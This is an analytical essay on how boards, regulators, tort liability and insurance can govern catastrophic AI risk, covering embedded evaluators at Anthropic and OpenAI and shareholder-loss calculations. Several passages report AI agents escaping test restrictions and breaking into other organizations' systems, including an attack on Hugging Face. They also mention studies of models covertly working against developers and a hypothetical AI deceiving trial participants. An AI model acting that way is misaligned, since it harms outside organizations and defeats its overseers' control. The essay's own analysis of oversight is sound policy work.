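Directors depend for their seats on people with an interest in the company. Shareholders elect them at an ordinary corporation, and special classes of stock often shift this power to founders or trustees, but not to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that a single share in Anthropic, which the founders vote collectively, will carry 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company issues. He also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

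Suits for breach of fiduciary duty come after the harm. The Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, and the shareholders' suit against TEPCO's former executives was still in the courts in 2025. By the time a court rules, a company may have paid out years of profits, and Strine points out that its stockholders will not have to return them. The threat of a suit can make directors careful, but only if they expect that someone will be able to sue after a catastrophe.

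Courts mostly review how directors reached a decision, so a Delaware judge would not decide whether a 0.5% chance of an epidemic was too high. A building inspector, by contrast, can reject an unsafe wall however carefully the builder planned it.

Finally, a careful company cannot bind its rivals. Strine compares competition without strict rules to a badly refereed soccer game, in which even the cleanest players commit deliberate fouls by the second half. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress. But according to Mowshowitz, the company's prospectus makes clear that it will not slow down alone. Better directors would not solve this problem, since an honest director may still fear a reckless rival, as Brandt did.

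### Dividing the work of safety

Boards can still do a good deal. The table separates what directors can do under their current duties from what only an outside body can do.

| Function | What a board can do | What needs an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable risk | Adopt a limit for its own company | Set one limit for all developers |
| Testing | Order tests and hire outside testers | Choose the testers and guarantee their access |
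| Stopping a release | Delay or refuse its own company's release | Stop a release that the board has approved |
| Hearing of danger | Require reports from managers and open a channel for employees | Receive reports that the company would rather keep private, and punish retaliation |
| Suing | Have the company sue its own officers for its losses | Sue for the public, including before a disaster |

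### Setting the acceptable risk

A board can decide not to release any model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic, and the business judgment rule will protect the decision. But the limit will not apply to competitors, and the same board can raise it.

Another question is who has the authority to choose. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) describes an objection from Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who think the two companies let unelected directors override shareholders for the sake of a social mission. Fried and Reiter are worried about investors, but people who might die in an epidemic have a similar complaint, since they did not choose the directors or trustees who decide how much danger they should face.

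Nuclear regulation offers an example of a public limit on risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal for people living near a reactor. Their risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. An AI regulator could not simply copy this goal, because it limits only the risk to each individual. A 0.5% chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over 8 billion people, is a risk of about 6 in 10 million for each person, which is barely above the nuclear goal, but the expected number of deaths is 5,000. A limit for AI would have to cover the total number of deaths or the chance of a mass-casualty event, as well as individual risk.

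### Testing, and the embedded evaluators

Ordering tests is good evidence that a board takes its duty of oversight seriously, but outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

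In September 2026 both leading developers promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Amodei made the commitment on 12 September, and Altman pledged to match it with "employee-like access".

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Its other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical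 and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

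OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees tell them, or they must prove it independently, before they publish it |
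| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of models | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz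 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but concluded, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

Even if evaluators had full access, the companies would still choose them. Financial audits show that this need not make outside review ineffective. A listed American company also selects and pays its auditor, but the law requires it to have one, and since 2002 a separate oversight board has inspected the auditors' work. The AI evaluators rely instead on contracts that each negotiated with the company.

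### Stopping a release

Any board can refuse to release a model, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the embedded evaluators cannot do either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's safety committee, which could act on them, but nothing further happens if the committee disagrees with Transluce.

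Under a system of prior approval, the developer in the epidemic example would need a public agency's approval before it went ahead, as drug companies do. It would have to show that a 0.5% chance of an epidemic was acceptable, not just that it had a record of careful deliberation. A rival would need approval too, at least to sell its model in the same country.

Deciding when to require approval is hard. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, because one of the two models involved was not available to the public. Approval could instead come in stages, as it has for nuclear reactors. A utility has traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. An AI developer could need permission for its largest training runs and again before using the model widely inside the company. This would give the agency power over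 research as well as products, and small mistakes in its rules could delay useful work for months.

Prior approval also depends on what the agency knows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, before the plane carried any passengers, and 346 people later died in crashes of the plane. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the MCAS flight-control program.

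### Hearing of danger

After *Marchand*, a board that has no way of learning about a central danger takes a legal risk, so directors have good reason to require regular safety reports. But if directors read a report and approve a release anyway, employees need someone outside the company to take their concerns to.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a violation of law. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the dangers that concerned them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report some of these dangers. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no law forbids the conduct they report.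 Large developers must also let those employees report anonymously within the company and must pass the reports to directors at least once a quarter.

The safety staff in the epidemic example could use this protection. A sales manager who came across their report would have to rely on more general laws. The authorities would still need legal power to act on the warning.

The embedded evaluators could give employees another place to raise concerns, but Apollo's terms at OpenAI make this difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to talk to more people. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging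 Face attack.

Investors learn little about AI risk from official filings. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Stavros Gadinis finds that Meta's AI risk factor for 2025 was a single sentence saying its AI initiatives might not succeed. Microsoft and Alphabet publish much more about safety, but in voluntary reports that their chief executives do not have to certify.

### Suing for the public

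On the day OpenAI named its evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the community's rights or safety) by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

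No stockholder could have brought this case. Bonta does not have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company lost money, and he could sue without waiting for anyone to die. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

The suit has drawbacks as a way of governing AI. It came four months after the attack, and nuisance law has no specific standard for how securely a company must test a model. The judge would have to decide that from competing expert testimony, which is close to the task Delaware judges decline when they defer to a board. A regulator could set written standards in advance for every company.

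### The case for starting inside the company

Critics of outside control reply that regulators know too little and move too slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Outside experts can also fall short. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. An agency would need far more time, staff and computing power.

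Gadinis goes further, arguing that companies make the most important decisions internally, including how to train a model, what to test and when to report a threat, and that corporations write the "first draft" of public law. Microsoft is his main example. A committee of senior researchers and engineers developed its AI principles in 2018, and the company turned them into binding internal rules. It has since reviewed more than 900 proposals for sensitive uses of AI, some of which reached the chief executive. Practices such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, spread across the industry. Gadinis thinks the EU's AI Act largely reproduced this structure.

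He is clearly right about some laws. Several large developers were writing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 made them compulsory. The European example is less convincing because the AI Act bans some practices outright, and many of its requirements for high-risk systems resemble older EU rules for machinery and medical devices.

Even where Gadinis is right, the history does not show that companies wrote good rules. They can choose standards they already meet or leave out the expensive ones. His own example of failure is OpenAI's decision not to report the future Tumbler Ridge attacker to the authorities. Canadian legislators are now considering whether to require such reports. Letting companies write the first rules may be a reasonable way to learn about a new danger, but if the risk is catastrophic, the public may not survive long enough to revise them.

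Others think boards need to do their existing job better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* argues that AI creates no new duties for boards but requires them to apply established ones under new conditions. It quotes Nora Denzel, a director of several technology companies, who uses the term "vibe governance" for boards that have a policy and some training but cannot say who is responsible or whether the controls work. Better board practices would help with dangers that a board has overlooked, but they would not resolve a disagreement between a well-informed board and the people it puts at risk.

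### Substitutes or partners

Board oversight can weaken the political case for regulation. According to CNA, AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. Legislators who accept this may decide to postpone a licensing law. Bebchuk and Tallarita feared that promises to serve stakeholders would have the same effect.

Legally, outside regulation and board oversight mostly support each other. Under the *Massey* rule, directors must try in good faith to obey a binding safety standard, and a board that demands honest test results produces the information a regulator needs. A common standard also makes it easier for a board to be careful, because the company has less to fear from its rivals.

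Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, the bank cannot choose them, and their agencies can order it to change. These powers only help if the agencies use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023.

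Public agencies can also become too close to the companies they supervise. In 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima accident partly on collusion between the government, the nuclear regulators and TEPCO. Moving a decision outside the company therefore does not ensure that someone independent will make it, but it does give the safety staff in the epidemic example a second body to report to. An agency could refuse permission to release the model if the directors dismissed the staff's report, and the directors could still decide not to release it if the agency missed the danger.

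## How much of a catastrophe shareholders would bear

The threat of damages suits gives a board a reason to protect the public only to the extent that shareholders would lose money in a catastrophe. They could lose their whole investment and still bear a small part of the harm. How small depends on five quantities:

- *B* is what the company gains by releasing the model.
- *p* is the chance that the release causes a catastrophe.
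- *H* is the total harm from the catastrophe, in dollars.
- *r* is the share of that harm that victims can recover in court.
- *E* is the value of the company, and so the most its shareholders can lose.

To a board that cared only about its shareholders' money, the release would be worth

*B* − *p* × min(*rH*, *E*)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. Counting everyone's losses, it would be worth

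*B* − *pH*

In a hypothetical example, a release would earn a company $20 billion but carry a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. The victims have a legal right to recover all of it, but the company is worth $1 trillion, so its shareholders can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which leaves them $10 billion ahead. The expected harm to everyone is $100 billion, so after counting the $20 billion in earnings, the release has an expected net loss of $80 billion. The shareholders would profit at any risk below 2%, but the release does more harm than good at any risk above 0.2%.

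Other values of *r* and *E* give these results:

| Share of harm victims can recover (*r*) | Company's value (*E*) | Shareholders' loss in a catastrophe | Shareholders' expected result | Their break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | +$10 billion | 2% |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | +$10 billion | 2% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | +$19 billion | 20% |
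| 100% | $100 billion | $100 billion | +$19 billion | 20% |
| 100% | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | 0 | 1% |
| 100% | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | −$80 billion | 0.2% |

Shareholders in a company worth $1 trillion would lose their whole investment once victims could recover a tenth of the harm, so better rights for victims beyond that point would not increase that loss. American courts mostly measure damages for a death by what the survivors lost, not by what life was worth to the person who died, so *r* might be about a tenth even if every family won. If only one family in ten won, *r* would be about a hundredth.

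The cap also affects which precautions are worth buying. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would be worth $50 billion in total and $5 billion to the shareholders. Halving the number of deaths would also be worth $50 billion in total, but nothing to the shareholders, who would lose the whole company either way.

The formula leaves out two important things. Customers may get much more from a model than they pay for it. If they gained an extra $80 billion, the release in the example would break even for society. A company can also lose heavily without paying damages, as Boeing did when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. A low *r* may therefore matter less than the table suggests, but the shareholders' loss still cannot exceed *E*.

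### Limited liability and companies that cannot pay

Shareholders' losses stop at *E* because of limited liability, the rule that they do not have to pay the company's debts. Someone who buys $1,000 of stock can lose at most $1,000. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) argues that this rule leads companies to spend too little on safety. It also argues that the rule draws too much investment into dangerous industries, because a project can make money for its owners while doing society more harm than good.

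Debt would further reduce what victims could collect. In bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid before injured people, who share what is left with ordinary creditors. Anthropic has roughly $500 billion in purchase commitments for chips and data centres, and it cannot cancel many of those commitments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, its suppliers would probably claim alongside the victims. The company could be worth as much as $2 trillion at its planned stock-market listing, by some estimates, but much of that value reflects hopes of growth that a catastrophe would destroy, so shareholders could lose $2 trillion while victims collected far less.

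A company can also reduce what victims can collect by putting its most dangerous work in a subsidiary. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies did this, and that after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Shell planned to hire contractors to ship its crude oil. They also cite a study by the economists Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that from 1967 to 1980 small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous industries, apparently to avoid liability. If Google DeepMind or xAI caused a catastrophe, victims might be able to sue only that subsidiary, unless its parent had helped decide to release the model.

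Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In the model, a person can spend *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does a fixed amount of damage *L*. The best choice for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But if the person is liable for any accident they cause, has assets *y* smaller than *L* and is indifferent to risk, they will minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. They take less care the poorer they are, and below some level of wealth they take none.

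The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes companies pay only for accidents they cause through carelessness. Suppose a $6 billion precaution would halve the 1% risk in the invented example. Under strict liability, where the company pays whether or not it was careful, the precaution would save shareholders only $5 billion, so they would not want to buy it. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would be worth buying if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because it would remove the whole $10 billion of expected liability. The company could then release the model and owe nothing, even though the remaining 0.5% risk has an expected cost of $50 billion.

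This complicates the case for strict liability, which the law professor Gabriel Weil supports. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that a negligence rule would encourage only well-established precautions, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. Shavell's point in favour of negligence therefore applies only to precautions that a court can identify. A company that might have to pay even if it was not negligent has more reason to look for new precautions, at least up to the limit of its assets.

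Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them could pay $20 billion, his estimate of the most a single company can insure commercially. On figures from mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI might be able to if its investors stayed calm. Anthropic then had annualized revenue of about $2 billion. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it could more plausibly survive such a claim now. But $20 billion is only 0.2% of the harm in the invented example.

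Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), though he says it did not fund the research. He concludes that other pressures matter more than developers' inability to pay. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, or even $80 billion, because both think the race for advanced AI will decide the future of humanity. Competition already rewards developers for fixing frequent faults that drive customers away, such as false answers, but gives them much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. If he is right, a larger *E* would change boards' decisions less than the formula implies.

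### What insurers will cover

Insurance could add to the money available for victims, and an insurer that expected to pay would have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work. But Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on any one claim. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

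A company that could not pay for the catastrophe has little reason to buy more insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 faces a $100,000 liability. If he insured against all of it, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would not have to bear even without insurance.

The insurance market for smaller AI losses has divided since 2025, with some insurers excluding AI from their policies and others selling cover written specifically for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has issued clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. Munich Re has insured customers since 2018 against models that become less accurate over time. Armilla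 launched a liability policy backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025, and AIUC launched publicly that July. Leung and colleagues relied mainly on insurers' public statements rather than paid claims, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit.

None of this helps the families in the epidemic example much. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses do not burn down in the same year, but a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues consider correlated losses the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

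Insurers could also exclude AI from directors' and officers' policies, the kind that paid for the Boeing and Meta settlements. Many of these policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. If insurers do exclude it, directors will have more of their own money at risk, but a stockholder who sues after a disaster will probably recover less.

### Extinction

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case, so *r* would be zero. The shareholders would die and the company would be worthless. Yet under the firm-specific model that Laster applied in *McRitchie*, the shareholders in the example would lose only their $1 trillion investment, the same as if a lawsuit bankrupted the company. A 1% chance of extinction would then count as an expected loss of $10 billion, so the risk would be worth taking for a gain of $20 billion.

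The acceptable risk falls sharply as directors count more of the loss:

| Losses that directors count | Cost of extinction | Highest risk worth taking for $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' investment in the company | $1 trillion | 2% |
| Diversified investors' shares in all companies | $100 trillion | 0.02% |
| Eight billion lives at $10 million each | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 4 million |

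The second row assumes that the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion and that each of this company's shareholders owns the same fraction of all the others. Directors serving these investors would accept only a hundredth of the risk, but they would still be counting the investors' portfolios and not their lives. An investor with $100,000 of the company's stock would gain $2,000 from the release. If she valued her own life at $10 million, the risk to her life alone would make her refuse any risk above 0.02%. Even the last row doesn't count the people who would have been born later.

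Few directors would knowingly accept a 2% chance of extinction. They would die too, and the business judgment rule would protect them if they refused. But they would have to refuse for their own reasons, because nobody could sue them after an extinction and the share price would give them little warning. An investor who sold her stock because she feared extinction would lose the proceeds as well if it happened. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times. The warning may help Anthropic if investors later claim that it misled them, but it does not make anyone pay for the risk.

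### A rival that would take the same risk

A company might make Brandt's argument that if it holds back, a rival will create the same danger. Suppose that if the company did not release its model, a rival would release an equally dangerous one with probability *q*, and that only one of the two models gets released. The company's release then adds only *p*(1 − *q*) to the risk. In the invented example, the release would be worthwhile for society if *q* were above 80%.

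However, this counts the rival's danger and ignores its profits. If the rival would have earned the same $20 billion, the company's release adds only (1 − *q*)*B* to total profits. The release as a whole is then worth

(1 − *q*)(*B* − *pH*)

which is still negative unless the rival is certain to go ahead. The objection can make a harmful release less harmful, but it cannot make it beneficial unless the company's model is safer or more useful than the rival's.

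How much shareholders would lose depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a rival's model started an epidemic, the rival would owe the damages and the company's shareholders might keep most of their money. This gives them a financial reason to let the rival take the risk, so liability can restrain a company even in a race. In an extinction, they would lose everything no matter whose model caused it. If they are sure that a rival would go ahead, their own company's release does not add to their expected losses, so the threat of losing their investment gives them no reason to hold back.

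Liability also cannot cover the harm a company causes by intensifying the race between AI developers. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would plausibly hold Meta responsible for that harm.

### Making shareholders bear more

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took.

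He gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

The proposal deals directly with the cap on shareholders' losses. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay $10 trillion after a catastrophe, but it can pay $100 billion for having taken a 1% chance of one. But $100 billion is enough only if such a system is certain to cause a smaller accident first. If it did so one time in ten, the award would have to be $1 trillion, the company's entire value. If such accidents were any rarer, the company could not pay a large enough award. Weil accepts that his approach works badly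 if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning.

A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed this was a danger. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely preventing that kind of accident correlates with preventing a catastrophe. Juries would need expert help to judge this, and experts might well disagree.

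Punitive damages also face serious legal obstacles. Courts usually award them only for malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional, and the award in the drug-trial example is 200 times the harm. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit. Weil's best reply is that regulators must also estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and they have to do it before they have seen how the system fails.

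He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, unless they had enough capital to cover the risk themselves. A developer could not deploy a model unless it convinced an insurer or its investors that the model was safe enough. Shavell's analysis suggests this would work only if insurers could observe how careful the developer was. If they could not, the developer would pay the same premium however it behaved and would have less to lose from an accident. *Acting with AI* (2026) raises the same concern about relying on insurance alone. To observe how careful a developer is, insurers would probably need the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.

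A minimum capital requirement has a different drawback, which is that it can exclude people who ought to be in the business, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Someone willing to pay the $100,000 expected cost of a chemical plant's accidents might not own the $2 million needed to cover the worst one. Among AI developers, such a rule would favour the richest, who are not necessarily the most careful.

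Compulsory insurance would add little to the money available after a very large disaster. Even $20 billion of cover would raise the amount in the invented example by only 2%, from $1 trillion to $1.02 trillion. The main benefit of requiring insurance would be that someone outside the company, with money at stake, would examine the model. Trout wants the requirement to cover only catastrophes, with one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

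The nuclear industry already has a pool of this kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator must buy insurance, and Congress later required all operators to contribute if any one of them has a serious accident. The Act limits the industry's total liability to what these arrangements provide, now about $16 billion, far less than the Fukushima accident cost TEPCO. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the limit helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage.

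They see a similar bargain as a way to persuade AI developers to accept government certification of their safety practices. Weil objects that the limit would leave the public with the worst of the risk, which makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims and not to prevent disasters. The invented example supports him, because a $16 billion limit would leave shareholders $4 billion ahead even if the catastrophe were certain, assuming damages were their only loss. A pool without a limit would keep the more useful part of the idea, since developers that had to pay for one another's accidents would have a reason to watch one another.

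Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay whatever the company could not, in proportion to their holdings. In the example, the company would be $9 trillion short, so an investor with $100,000 of its stock would owe another $900,000. She would probably never have to pay, but investors would consider the risk when they bought the shares. A 1% chance of owing $9 trillion would lower the company's value by about $90 billion, and the board would see that cost before it voted on the release.

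Critics replied that victims would struggle to collect from shareholders in other states and countries. Shares would also tend to pass to people with few assets, and many ordinary investors would go bankrupt long before they had paid $900,000. Defenders of limited liability add that companies have rarely left their victims unpaid, although that record contains nothing like an AI catastrophe. California held shareholders liable for their share of company debts until 1931, so the idea is workable in principle. Hansmann and Kraakman themselves say that the evidence does not settle whether it would be better than the present rule.

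No amount of money collected afterwards could compensate for extinction. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium in advance for disasters that no private insurer will cover, and spend the money on safety. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, since nobody would be left to make a claim. In the invented example, where the risk is 1%, the developer would owe $100 billion, five times what it expected to earn, and would not release the model. If officials put the risk at 0.1%, it would owe $10 billion and would release it.

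## What AI companies have done when safety cost money

Delaware law lets directors give up profit to protect the public, within wide limits, but rarely requires them to. A few decisions the leading AI developers have made since 2023 show how they have used that freedom. In most of these decisions, the companies also stood to gain from caution, so their motives are hard to separate.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

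On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of its six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave almost no details.

When the directors dismissed Altman, they put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within three days, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had threatened to leave. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their board seats.

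The directors do not seem to have removed Altman over a particular danger, though many people remember his firing as a fight between safety and profit. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for about three days before Altman returned, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old directors had lost trust in Altman and were not worried about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never released the full report. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was at least part of the reason, because the board could not oversee a dangerous technology without information it could trust.

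No law required the dismissal, and investors and employees had strong financial reasons to oppose it. It is the clearest case of an AI company's directors accepting a large cost, but their decision held for less than a week.

### Anthropic's pledge and its refusals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic removed the promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in the newsletter itbb, reports that Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic also turned some of its own safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

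Anthropic may still pause, but only if it is leading the field and also faces a material risk of catastrophe, which Memorandum, another newsletter, calls a "dual condition". If two developers are level, neither is leading, so a company with this policy would not be committed to stopping in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Brandt, the director who feared a careless rival, reasoned the same way, and Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would not make anyone safer. But the change also helped Anthropic compete, and it came in the month the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Under the previous version of the policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the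 directors and trustees presumably knew about this one and did not stop it. The pledge had been valuable in large part because Anthropic made it before anyone knew what keeping it would cost.

In the same month, Anthropic made a decision that did cost it business. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however it ends.

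The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit engineers and win customers who dislike surveillance. But no accident had forced the company to refuse, and it could have avoided the loss by accepting the government's terms.

Anthropic also limited sales of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, because the model was so good at finding ways to break into software. It gave access only to selected organizations. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day of the announcement. Despite that security failure, the decision to limit sales is unusually good evidence about Anthropic's motives, because many customers would have paid for the model and, as in the epidemic example, most of the people at risk were not customers.

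### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

The next decisions came after AI agents in tests or training got past their restrictions and into other organizations' systems. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and error. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

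Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

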